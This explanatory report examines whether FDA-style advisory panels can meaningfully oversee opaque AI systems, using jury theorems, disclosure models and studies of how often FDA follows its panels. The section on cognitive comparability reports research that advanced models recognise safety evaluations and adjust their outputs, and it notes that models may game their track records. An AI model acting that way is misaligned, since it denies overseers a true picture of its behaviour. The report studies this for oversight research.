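# Can human advisory panels oversee AI systems they do not understand?

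## What advisory panels do, and what it means not to understand an AI system

An advisory panel is a group of outsiders whom a government or company asks to review something and give advice, which it is free to reject. Governments have long used panels to review medicines, vaccines and pollution limits, and now they and AI companies also use them to review AI systems. These systems are unusually hard to review because nobody, including the engineers who built them, can fully explain how they arrive at their outputs.

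The Digital Health Advisory Committee, which advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines and medical devices, faced this difficulty at a public online meeting on 6 November 2025 about chatbots as a treatment for mental illness. FDA staff asked the members to consider an imaginary prescription app that would treat adults with major depression by imitating a conversation with a therapist. The app would be built on a large language model (software that learns from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies). Staff then asked the members to suppose that patients could buy the app without a prescription, or that the patients were children. The 11 members sat in silence when asked about children, Law360 reported. The chair, Ami Bhatt, told the agency, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say" (Craven, 2025, *FDA questions on genAI-enabled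 chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*).

The members were more specific about the over-the-counter version. They wanted randomised controlled trials, which assign patients by chance to the treatment or to a comparison group, and they wanted these run independently of the developer. They also wanted safety data covering several years and thousands of people. Craven does not report that any member asked how the model works internally.

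### Advice without a veto

In this report, "convening body" means the agency, government or company that sets up a panel, asks it questions and receives its advice. "Sponsor" means the firm whose product or system the panel reviews.

Under FDA's regulations, an advisory committee ordinarily has a fixed membership, a defined purpose and regular meetings, and provides independent expertise rather than representing a particular interest. Consulting firms that FDA hires do not qualify, nor do groups that act as tribunals or run operations.

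An advisory panel has less power than a regulator, which can approve a product, refuse it or take it off the market. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*, the head of the FDA has "sole discretion" over how to act on any matter a panel considers. A panel also has less access than an auditor, who checks an organisation's own records against a standard, whereas panel members mostly read what other people have prepared for them. Some boards hold a veto, such as a hospital's ethics board, which can stop a medical study by refusing it, but a product may still go ahead after an advisory panel votes no.

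### An FDA meeting from start to finish

FDA first decides whether to hold a meeting at all. The director of the division reviewing the product usually makes that choice, according to FDA's public guide. For a drug with a new active ingredient, Congress requires FDA either to consult a panel or to give the sponsor a summary of its reasons for not doing so. But the letter containing those reasons stays confidential if the drug is not approved (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023, *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees*). FDA has enough discretion that the number of meetings can change sharply from one year to the next. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a publication of the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 38 meetings in 2024 and 11 between January and 6 November 2025.

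FDA also picks the members. A panel usually has nine standing members who serve for up to four years, and the agency can add temporary members for a meeting. Most panels include a consumer representative and an industry representative. FDA screens members for financial conflicts and must publish any waiver it grants. Daval and Kesselheim cite data showing that fewer than 1 percent of members took part under a waiver between 2012 and 2018. Financial screening does not detect a member's prior commitment to a product. In June 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) reported on the membership of a panel that was about to consider easing restrictions on several unapproved drugs. The next month, the panel narrowly recommended broader use of four of them, although *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) described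 a lack of substantive evidence for their benefits and safety.

FDA staff set the agenda and write the questions for the panel. In *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), FDA advises its staff to avoid leading questions and double negatives, and advises a chair who wants a vote on another question to check with officials first. Members receive briefing papers two to three weeks before the meeting, and the public can read them at least 48 hours before it. According to Chance's *FDA Advisory Committees*, an article in a statisticians' magazine, the papers contain analyses by both the sponsor and FDA. Having two analyses is a safeguard, since each side has a reason to point out the other's errors. But the panel will learn of a fault that both sides missed only if a member or a public speaker happens to know of it.

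A meeting usually opens with a statement on conflicts of interest, followed by presentations from the sponsor and FDA, a public hearing of about an hour, discussion, and a vote. The chatbot meeting had no sponsor because the product did not exist, but the public gave 16 presentations. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) lists founders of AI companies alongside some of their sharpest critics. When a panel votes, FDA recommends that all members vote simultaneously, so that early votes cannot sway later ones, and that someone then read out each name and vote. Some meetings, such as those on trial design, typically end without a vote, and FDA tells prospective members that their main contribution is to the discussion.

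FDA makes the final decision and does not have to follow the panel's advice, though its decisions matched that advice in 78 percent of cases from 2008 to 2015. In November 2020 no member of a panel voted in favour of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm), but FDA approved it in 2021. The agency published a short response to some of the members' points, but Daval and Kesselheim found that it does not routinely explain how it uses panels' advice, and that it does not respond to the panel at all when it turns a product down.

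This procedure is based on the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. In 1970, a House committee estimated that there were more than 1,800 advisory bodies, and members of Congress had begun to worry about a "fifth branch" of government (Feinstein and Hemel, *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, 2020). The current law (U.S. Code, *Federal Advisory Committees*, 2022) requires a panel's membership to be fairly balanced in its points of view, and requires safeguards against improper influence by the appointing authority or any special interest. Agencies must announce meetings and open them to the public, unless the agency head gives written reasons for closing a session. They must also keep detailed minutes and let people inspect the panel's papers, except for material exempt under freedom-of-information law, such as trade secrets.

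The Act also leaves the agency in charge. A federal officer must call or approve every meeting, must be present, and may adjourn it. The Act has very few rules about what happens to the advice afterwards. The government has to respond to Congress only when a panel advises the President. It then has a year from the panel's public report to tell Congress what it proposes to do or why it will do nothing. A company's own panel falls outside the Act unless it advises the federal government.

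### Why a reviewer may not understand a system

A system is opaque to reviewers who cannot trace its outputs to reasons they can follow. Writing about machine learning in 2016, the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of this opacity, which call for different remedies: secrecy, lack of training, and the nature of learned models.

The simplest reason a panel may not understand an AI system is secrecy. A company may withhold its training data, its test results or the model itself, and disclosure solves this problem. At the chatbot meeting, two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked for partial disclosure. They urged FDA to require interfaces through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could test a model and simulate a crisis.

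Disclosure is much less useful to a reviewer who lacks the training to use what is disclosed. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 current and former members of FDA panels in 2024, and about 71 percent said they had lacked basic knowledge of the regulatory process. Some who were new to the panels, or were not physicians or scientists, said they knew nothing about statistical analysis or trial design. The sample is small and the gaps did not concern AI, but the FDA's advisory system is one of the most established anywhere, and it had no set training programme for most of these members beyond ethics and conflicts of interest. The remedy for this kind of gap is to train members or appoint people who already have the skills.

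Neither disclosure nor expertise removes the opacity of learned models. A training process produces a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous number of numerical settings until the outputs fit the goal. Engineers do not write its rules line by line, and the finished system contains no readable list of reasons. Even an expert with the complete file of settings cannot, in general, tell why the model gave one answer and not another. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) makes the same point about public agencies, where even technically trained administrators find it difficult to audit or interpret such systems. Disclosure helps a little, because it lets experts run a wider range of tests, but how much it achieves may vary greatly with the system. Publishing the formula behind a simple points-based welfare score could settle most questions about it,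 while publishing the settings of a large language model would leave most questions about the model open.

Secrecy and lack of training both contribute to information asymmetry, in which the party under review knows more than the reviewer. The sponsor of a learned model does not fully understand it either, but still knows far more than the panel about how its staff built the system and which tests went badly.

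### Judging a system by what it does

People can judge what a thing does without knowing how it works, and medicine has long relied on this. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still have no settled account of how it steadies mood. Since 1962, US law has required evidence that a drug is effective as well as safe, and that evidence comes from trials. A panel reviewing such a drug needs people who understand the disease and the statistics, but they don't need to know how the drug works.

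The chatbot panel reasoned in the same way, drawing its evidence from what the systems did. John Torous, a psychiatrist, wanted agreement on whether trials should compare a chatbot with a medication, a walk, or a chat with a machine about something else. He also proposed that regulators assume the worst about each product until proven otherwise. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth described a randomised trial of his team's system, Therabot, with strong improvements in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Two other researchers reported that language models had given particularly unsafe responses to prompts about delusions and suicide.

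The comparison with medicines has limits, though. A pill's chemistry stays the same after approval, while developers keep changing their software. When one member asked how often a continuously changing system would need fresh validation, Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research organisation, cautioned that evaluating such systems is nearly impossible, especially with the FDA's limited resources. Chatbots are also harder to test because they accept any message, and no test covers more than a small fraction of the possibilities, whereas a drug trial follows a limited set of outcomes in patients who resemble the future users. A pharmacologist who knows how a drug acts can often predict a dangerous interaction before anyone has tried the combination. A panel that doesn't know how an AI system works, and has only a record of its behaviour, has much less basis for predicting what it will do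 when real use differs from the test conditions.

How badly this limits a panel depends on its job. Some reviewers examine single decisions, such as a fraud alert on one welfare claim or a risk score at one bail hearing. They need the reasons for that particular output, and an average error rate is a poor substitute. If they know only that a system errs in five cases out of a hundred, they can't tell whether the case they are reviewing is one of the five. Other panels, such as FDA's product panels, review a whole system before anyone uses it, and evidence from many cases suits that task. Others advise a regulator on what to demand of a class of products. That was the task in November 2025, and it is part of the work of the European Union's scientific panel on general-purpose AI. Members can do this even if none of them could explain the systems, provided they know how such systems tend to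 fail.

### A working test of meaningful oversight

Because these bodies do such different work, this report compares them using its own test, which isn't taken from any statute or agency. A panel's oversight is meaningful if it meets all three conditions: the panel can detect faults (detection), is free to report them (independence), and produces findings that change what happens (effect). A panel that cannot tell a good system from a bad one fails the test even if it is influential, as does an expert panel that the convening body ignores.

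The main threat to independence is capture, the steering of a reviewing body towards the interests of those it reviews or those who appoint it. Money is the familiar means, but appointments and control of information also work. Feinstein and Hemel examined the campaign contributions of more than a thousand randomly selected members of federal advisory committees over 21 years. The committees leaned left under Democratic administrations and right under Republican ones, although the law requires them to be balanced. This does not prove that anyone gave dishonest advice, but it does mean that the people who receive the advice influence its content.

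A panel's effect is the hardest of the three to establish. When an agency's decision matches a panel's vote, the agency may have followed the advice because the panel gave it, which is called agency deference, or it may have reached the same view from the same data unaided. Panels can also have an effect other than through their votes. Daval and Kesselheim cite research by the political scientist Susan Moffitt, who found that two panel meetings on the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) led to the first reports in the popular press of its link to heart problems, before the drug left the market in 2004. The chatbot panel's effect is still uncertain. Nine months after the meeting, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

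## What formal theory predicts when reviewers know less than those they review

Formal theory bears mainly on whether a panel can detect faults. Mathematicians have worked out when a group of fallible people outperforms its individual members. Economists have modelled how much a reviewer can learn from a party that wants a particular verdict, and philosophers have asked how someone without expertise can sensibly decide which expert to believe. Most of this work predates modern AI, and much of it assumes that somebody involved knows the facts.

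### When a majority does better than its members

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet asked how the reliability of a vote depends on the number of people voting. His jury theorem covers a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every member has the same probability p of choosing correctly, that p is above one half, and that errors are independent, so that one member's mistake gives no hint about the next member's vote. A group with an odd number of members, n, then reaches the correct decision with probability

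P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where the sum runs over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of members who vote correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. Each term gives the chance that exactly k members are right, and the sum covers every possible correct majority.

If the 11 members of a panel vote independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 75 percent of the time. With 101 such members, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 percent as the panel grows. But if each member is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority on a panel of 11 will be right about 37 percent of the time, and a larger panel will do worse.

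Ignorance alone would not lower members' accuracy to 45 percent, since people who guess between two options are right about half the time. Members who do worse than that must be relying on misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who are usually right may still be usually wrong about a particular kind of case, such as a trial with a lying witness who seems honest. An AI system that performs well in demonstrations but fails in rare conditions could mislead a panel in the same way.

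Unequal ability also weakens the theorem. Suppose a panel has one machine-learning specialist who is right 80 percent of the time and two generalists who are each right 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of the three is right about 74 percent of the time, so the agency would do better to ask the specialist alone. But an agency often can't tell in advance which member is most accurate.

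Condorcet's theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether a chatbot relieves depression better than a comparison treatment, even if the available evidence cannot settle it. But the question of whether the benefit justifies the risk to children depends partly on values, and philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers. A vote may be a fair way to decide them, but the theorem gives no reason to think the majority is right.

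### One briefing, many readers

Independence is the assumption that real panels most obviously violate. Members who vote simultaneously cannot copy one another's votes, but they have read the same briefing papers, heard the same presentations, and may have swayed one another in discussion. Papers that mislead one member will probably mislead others.

Condorcet's model treats each vote as a separate signal about the truth, but in Dietrich and List's (2004) *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, the votes all depend on a single body of evidence, which may be misleading. Dietrich and List define a competent member as one who is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would. The ideal observer draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence, but can still be wrong when the evidence is misleading. For example, an innocent person's hair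 might blow onto a crime scene and convince everybody that they are guilty.

Let e be the probability that the evidence points towards the truth, and let M be the majority's accuracy under Condorcet's formula. In the simplest version of the model, the panel is right with probability e × M + (1 − e) × (1 − M), because it can succeed either by reading sound evidence correctly or by misreading misleading evidence. Suppose the evidence in the briefing is sound 80 percent of the time, and each of 11 members has a 60 percent chance of reading it as the ideal observer would. The panel is then right about 65 percent of the time. Adding members raises that figure towards 80 percent but never beyond it.

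| Number of members | Independent members, each right 60% of the time | Independent members, each right 45% of the time | Shared briefing, sound 80% of the time, which each member reads well 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 56% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% | 65% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% | 79% |

A shared briefing also changes how much confidence a lopsided vote deserves. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2002) explains that in Condorcet's model, confidence in a verdict depends on the members' competence and the margin in votes, but not on the size of the panel, so an 8–3 vote is as convincing as a 53–48 vote. Someone who starts with no view either way should be about 99 percent confident in an 11–0 vote by independent members who are each right 60 percent of the time. If the members share the briefing described above, that confidence should be about 79 percent, and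 no number of additional votes for the same verdict could raise it above 80 percent.

Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, started instead from the correlation between each pair of votes, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means the two members are always right or wrong together. Under one of his formulas, a correlation of only about 0.14 cancels the advantage of 11 members over one when each is right 60 percent of the time. But he also found voting patterns in which correlation does not reduce the majority's accuracy, so the correlation between pairs is not enough to determine how much accuracy a panel has lost.

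A body that convenes a panel can gain more from a second source of evidence than from adding people to read the existing one. The FDA gives panel members its own analysis alongside the sponsor's, which helps, though less when both analyses use the same trial data.

### What an interested party will reveal

Much of a panel's evidence comes from the sponsor, which usually wants approval. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender advising a receiver, whose decision affects them both. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver cannot check it.

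Suppose a system's risk could be any number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and only the sponsor knows it. The panel wants the strictness of the restrictions to match the risk, while the sponsor wants it 0.1 lower. If the panel believed exact figures, a sponsor whose system had a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. If the panel compensated by adding 0.1 to every figure, the sponsor would report 0.3, so no exact report can be credible.

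A vaguer report can be credible. If the sponsor says only whether the risk is above or below 0.7, the panel sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". A sponsor whose risk is exactly 0.7 would like restrictions of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either answer. Sponsors with lower risks do better by saying "below", and those with higher risks by saying "above". Every sponsor therefore tells the truth, but the panel learns only which range the risk falls in.

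Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, communication in this setting always takes this form. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) replaces some incorrect statements in their proof that such outcomes exist, without changing the result. Less information passes as the two sides' interests diverge. If the sponsor in the example wanted restrictions 0.01 looser than the panel did, its report could distinguish up to seven ranges. With a difference of 0.05, the maximum is three, and at 0.25 or more the panel learns nothing from the report.

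Panels do much better when sponsors can prove what they report. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied sellers who may stay silent but cannot lie. For example, five firms might have products that fail 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent of the time, each with test results that prove its rate. If all five stay silent, the panel assumes the average, 3 percent, so the firms at 1 and 2 percent gain by disclosing. The three silent firms now average 4 percent, so the firm at 3 percent discloses too. The last two average 4.5 percent, so the firm at 4 percent also discloses. Only the firm at 5 percent is still silent, and the panel can infer its rate. A sceptical panel can therefore learn every firm's rate by treating silence as bad news.

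John Torous's proposal at the chatbot meeting, to assume the worst about each product, would turn this reasoning into policy. It only works if the agency follows through. A panel can recommend rejecting sponsors that withhold information, but if the agency regularly approves them anyway, they have no reason to disclose it. Sponsors must also be unable to choose which results to show. A firm can run 20 tests and submit only the best one without lying, and a panel that doesn't know about the other 19 cannot hold the omission against the firm.

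### When the sponsor does not know either

The models of Crawford and Sobel, of Grossman, and of Milgrom all assume an informed sponsor. That assumption fails for learned AI systems, because developers often cannot say how those systems will behave in untested conditions.

If half of all firms in the example with five failure rates never measured theirs, a silent firm may simply not know its rate. The panel's best estimate for a silent firm is then about 3.4 percent, which combines untested firms, averaging 3 percent, with firms that are hiding bad results. Firms with better rates still disclose them because the panel is sceptical of silence. But a firm that knows its rate is 4 or 5 percent gains by staying silent, and the panel cannot tell it apart from an untested firm.

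A demand for disclosure cannot produce facts that nobody has, so somebody has to run the tests. The chatbot panel's request for trials independent of the developer was therefore more useful than a request for the developer's files would have been. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) adapts Crawford and Sobel's model to senders who must first acquire their information, usually at a cost. This version fits an AI company better, because the company decides how much to find out about its own product and has a reason not to run an expensive test if it expects bad news.

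Companies also have trouble supervising the systems they build. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses principal-agent theory, the economics of delegating work, to analyze AI systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. Kolt warns that monitoring, a standard remedy for badly behaved agents, might not work when nobody can interpret a system's decisions. A panel that relies on the sponsor for information about such a system is relying on a source that has similar trouble understanding it.

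### How a novice can judge an expert

A panel that cannot establish the facts itself has to decide whom to believe. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that advanced knowledge will always require such trust, because no one can personally verify everything they rely on. He thought it rational to depend on experts, since their peers cross-examine them and outsiders can see from their disagreements which questions remain unsettled.

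In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice should choose between experts. His answer, as summarised in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), is that the novice can look at how well each expert argues against rivals, whether other experts agree, how accurate each has been in the past, and whether any has a conflict of interest.

Panels already use some of this evidence, and its quality varies. A good debater may win an exchange while being wrong. Agreement among ten experts means little if nine are repeating the tenth. Similarly, 11 readers of one misleading briefing are little better than one. Past accuracy is the most useful evidence when it is available, because a novice can often check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. For example, someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens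 on the predicted day.

This problem arises twice with an advisory panel, because the members must judge the sponsor's engineers and the officials they advise must then judge the members. An official who knows nothing about machine learning may only be able to judge a panel's warning by the members' reputations and how many of them agreed.

Rost argues that Goldman's tests fail when the expert is an advanced AI system, because no community of human peers can benchmark it and its track record comes largely from evaluations that it may learn to game. This is a good reason not to take a system's word about itself. The argument applies less to the engineers and outside researchers who testify about the system, because they still have rivals, reputations and financial interests that a panel can examine.

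### The argument from cognitive comparability

These doubts are part of a broader argument about government. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, contends that political theory has always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable mental abilities. Citizens can assess the official reasons for a decision only if they can follow them, and legislators can hold a central bank to account only if they can judge its performance. Rost applies the argument to an imagined superintelligent system with limited authority over people, and then to the human bodies that oversee existing AI.

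The argument depends on why people cannot follow a system's reasoning. They may lack the tools to read it, a problem that better research could solve. But the reasoning might also exceed what a human mind can follow even with complete access, in which case disclosure would stop helping because the panel would understand too little of what it received.

Rost also expects safeguards to fail together when overseers cannot evaluate performance at all. Such overseers cannot judge explanations, ask useful questions or know when to impose a penalty. An advisory panel in that position may be fully independent, but it has no findings of its own for the agency to act on. By contrast, a central bank that explains itself poorly can still answer to a legislature that questions its leaders and can replace them, so one strong check makes up for a weak one.

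Part of this conclusion is true by definition. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate a system well enough for the usual mechanisms to work, so oversight is bound to fail beyond that point. Rost addresses a similar objection, that a system defined as smarter than everyone is sure to fail democratic standards of accessible reasoning, and replies that applying the same standards to existing institutions gives mixed results, which shows that not everything fails them. Whether any real AI system has reached that point of radical difference is a separate, empirical question.

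Rost looks for early signs of this in existing arrangements, rating each on six criteria such as accountability and legitimacy. FDA regulation of AI medical devices was strained or failing on one criterion, the use of risk scores in criminal sentencing and the European Union's AI Act on three each, the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) on four, and AI companies' voluntary commitments on all six. Arrangements for more capable systems tend to do worse, but the bodies that deal with the most capable systems also have the weakest legal powers. Rost made all the ratings alone, and accepts that there are too few cases to tell whether capability or weak legal powers explains the pattern.

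The most worrying evidence Rost cites is research finding that advanced models can recognise safety evaluations with nearly 80 percent accuracy and adjust their outputs accordingly. A panel could therefore have a model's complete files and full test results and still not know how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

A common reply is that reviewers don't need to match the ability of whoever did the work, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but most people can confirm with pencil and paper that 83 and 97 do. Similarly, a simple program can check every step of a formal proof that the program's users could never have devised.

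Institutions rely on the same principle. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as skilled as the weapons designers they are watching. American courts review decisions by agencies that know far more science than judges do. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how the law made this possible by requiring agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information. The courts then often judge whether a decision was plausible, which is easier than judging whether it was correct. Even that can be too hard for a judge. During deliberations over a technical dispute about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

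Caputo suggests that AI could make such checking easier by translating technical material and pointing out the assumptions a conclusion depends on. That could help a panel facing thousands of pages. But if every member used the same AI tool, its mistakes would mislead them all at once, just as a bad briefing would.

The reply is most convincing when a fault produces evidence that a reviewer can examine. One transcript of a chatbot encouraging suicide proves that the chatbot can do so, whatever is happening inside the model. Finding a prompt that triggers this may take great skill, but a panel with no technical training can recognise the result. And as Rost notes, a regulator can order a system shut down without knowing how it works.

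A claim that a system is safe is much harder to check, because it covers every conversation the system might have. Suppose testers hold 3,000 randomly chosen conversations with a chatbot and see no dangerous reply. They can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate of dangerous replies is below about 1 in 1,000. (The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.) A product that handles a million conversations a day could stay within that limit and still give nearly 1,000 dangerous replies daily. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both, whereas nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without worrying that the inspection changes them.

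Checking also fails when the reviewer cannot recognise a good answer. A long treatment plan may contain an error that only a doctor more skilled than anyone on the panel would notice. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't solve this, since the explanation is another output and may not describe how the model reached it.

A panel's usefulness therefore depends largely on what the convening body asks it. A panel of modest expertise can judge whether a system failed in a given set of cases, but it is poorly placed to judge whether the system is safe unless someone can break that question into claims small enough to check. Researchers have tried to do this in experiments where AI systems debate in front of a weaker judge.

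### What models can establish about real panels

A theorem's conclusion is guaranteed for a real panel only if the panel meets the theorem's assumptions, and someone has to check whether it does. The 60 percent figure in the worked example is invented. Measuring the true figure would require knowing the correct answers to the questions a panel decided, and for most panels nobody has a record of them. In medicine, some answers emerge later, as when a drug turns out to be harmful years after a vote. But this reveals mistakes only about products that reached the market, and rarely shows whether a rejected product would have been safe.

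The voting models also leave out much of what panel members do. In Condorcet's model, voters choose between two answers to a question someone else has set, whereas the chatbot panel specified what evidence it would want to see. A single member who spots a flaw in a trial may change everyone's mind, and the final vote count would not show that member's contribution.

Models are more useful for exposing bad inferences, such as inferring that a panel has influence from a high agreement rate, the share of cases in which the agency's decision matches the panel's vote. Suppose agency staff and a panel work separately from the same file. The staff reach the conclusion an ideal observer would in 90 percent of cases, and the panel's majority does so in 75 percent. Their conclusions would match 70 percent of the time even if the agency never looked at the panel's vote.

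## How often agencies follow their panels, and what that shows

Since 2008, FDA's decisions have matched its panels' votes in roughly 78 to 88 percent of cases, depending on who counted and how. A high agreement rate can't by itself establish that the panels influenced those decisions, and FDA also chooses who sits on the panels and which questions they see.

### What the voting records contain

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examines FDA panel meetings from 2008 through 2015, including those on drugs and devices. For each of 376 meetings with a vote, it checks whether FDA acted within a year on the panel's answer to one yes-or-no question. FDA departed from the panel's advice 22 percent of the time, and in three quarters of those cases it was stricter than the panel.

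Many of these departures were delays. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) found that FDA was stricter than the panel in 62 cases. Of these, 48 concerned new products that the panel had supported, and FDA later approved 29 of the 48.

FDA followed panels less often on products already on sale. At 27 meetings, panels voted on safety actions, such as adding a warning to a label or withdrawing a product. In 12 of those cases, FDA had not taken a recommended step a year later. The sample is small, but the result matters for oversight because the panels were voting on whether a product in use had a fault that needed fixing.

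*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered only drugs, but over a longer period. The researchers collected the minutes of 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found 298 votes they could compare with an FDA action. By the end of November 2022, FDA's actions matched 262 of those votes, or 88 percent. The match on safety actions was also 88 percent (23 of 26), perhaps partly because FDA had more time to act.

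The two studies seem to contradict each other about FDA's caution. Zhang and colleagues found that when FDA and a panel disagreed, FDA was usually stricter. Daval and colleagues found that in 20 of 25 disagreements over new drugs, FDA had approved a drug the panel voted against. The findings differ mostly because the two teams checked outcomes at different times, as Daval and colleagues' figures for new drugs show.

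| | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable votes that FDA followed | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Unfavourable votes that FDA followed | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements in which FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

(The totals are smaller in the last column because it leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced.)

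After one year, the FDA was stricter than its panels in 73 percent of disagreements, almost the same share Zhang and colleagues found. Over the following years, it approved most of the drugs it had held back and a third of those that panels had rejected. Among drugs that eventually won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

An approval two years after a "no" vote does not necessarily mean that FDA overruled its panel, since the sponsor may have returned with better data. But FDA rarely asked the panel to review the new data. Panels voted a second time on only eight drugs. They had rejected six of these the first time, and they supported all eight the second time.

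Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, saw a bias towards approval in the later figures. In a commentary described in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023), she suggested that FDA's real question to its panels was "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" The figures fit that reading, but the number of approvals would grow over time whatever the agency's attitude, because sponsors can resubmit rejected drugs and approved drugs seldom leave the market.

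All of these counts omit meetings without a vote. Of the 759 panel meetings FDA held in the period that Zhang and colleagues studied, only 404 included a voting question. The chatbot meeting of November 2025 had no product to approve, so there was no decision to compare with the panel's advice. Even when a panel votes, the result leaves out much of the day's discussion. Audrey Zhang, the study's lead author, told Brennan that her method would miss the hesitation some members express when they vote.

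### Agreement without influence

A panel and an agency's staff who work separately can agree even more often than the 70 percent in the earlier example. Suppose each is right in 90 percent of cases and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are then right in 81 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong in 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). If there are only two possible answers, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so they agree in 82 percent of cases.

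In practice the two bodies' mistakes are probably related, because both bodies read much of the same evidence. If each body shares half of its mistakes with the other, they will agree in 90 percent of cases, which is more often than the FDA and its panels agree.

An agency might also adopt the panel's vote in some cases and decide the rest alone. If each body is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, an agreement rate of 88 percent means that the agency defers in a third of cases. If each is right only 80 percent of the time, they would agree in 68 percent of cases without any deference, so the same 88 percent means that the agency defers in more than 60 percent. The observed rate is therefore compatible with no deference and with a great deal of it. Estimating how often the agency defers would require knowing how accurate each body is and how often they make the same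 mistakes.

However, panels and FDA agreed more often than they would have by chance. Of the new drugs put to a vote, panels supported 69 percent, and FDA had approved 63 percent a year later. If the votes and decisions had been unrelated, they would have matched about 55 percent of the time, but they matched 86 percent. The votes may have influenced FDA, or the panels and FDA may have reached the same conclusions from the same trial results.

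Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a divided panel than from a united one. The agency may have been deferring to strong votes, but the same pattern would appear if it ignored votes altogether, because evidence clear enough to unite a panel will usually convince the staff as well.

An agreement rate can also understate a panel's influence. If a panel rejects a drug, the sponsor may run another trial to address its objections, and FDA may approve the drug based on the results. The panel has then changed the outcome, perhaps for the better, but the case counts as a disagreement in a study with a long follow-up.

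### Which cases a panel sees, and who sits on it

The agreement rate also depends on how hard the cases are. If an agency refers only easy cases, which it and the panel each get right 98 percent of the time, they will agree in 96 percent of them even if neither influences the other. If it refers only hard cases, which each gets right 70 percent of the time, they will agree in 58 percent. An agency could raise its agreement rate considerably just by referring easier cases.

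FDA's choice of which cases to send to panels could raise or lower its rate of agreement with them. *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs* (Lavertu and Weimer, 2011) found that FDA often consulted panels when a drug was of a new kind, when the political stakes were high, or when it lacked expertise of its own. Those cases are likely to be harder, which makes frequent agreement more impressive. But an agency that fears embarrassment could avoid referring cases where it expects the panel to disagree. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) warns that some of the agreement may be an artefact of such selection.

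FDA also chooses many of the voters for a particular meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined 88 drug meetings and found that temporary members made up half of those taking part. FDA's actions matched the panels' recommendations 85 percent of the time. The majority view of temporary members matched FDA's action in 87.5 percent of cases, compared with 80.7 percent for permanent members, a difference that could be due to chance. Appointing temporary members gives FDA the opportunity to pick people for their views shortly before each vote, but these results are not evidence that it does so.

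### How a study could isolate deference

To measure deference, a researcher needs to know what the agency would have decided without the vote. FDA could find out by sending a random half of its borderline applications to panels and comparing its decisions on the two halves. It would be easier for staff to write down a provisional decision before each meeting and seal it. If FDA regularly changed its decision when the panel voted the other way, but seldom when the panel agreed, the meeting would probably be the reason.

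Even this would not fully separate deference from persuasion. A panel member might point out a flaw that the staff had missed in a trial, and the staff might then agree on the merits. The distinction matters less for oversight, because the panel has had an effect either way.

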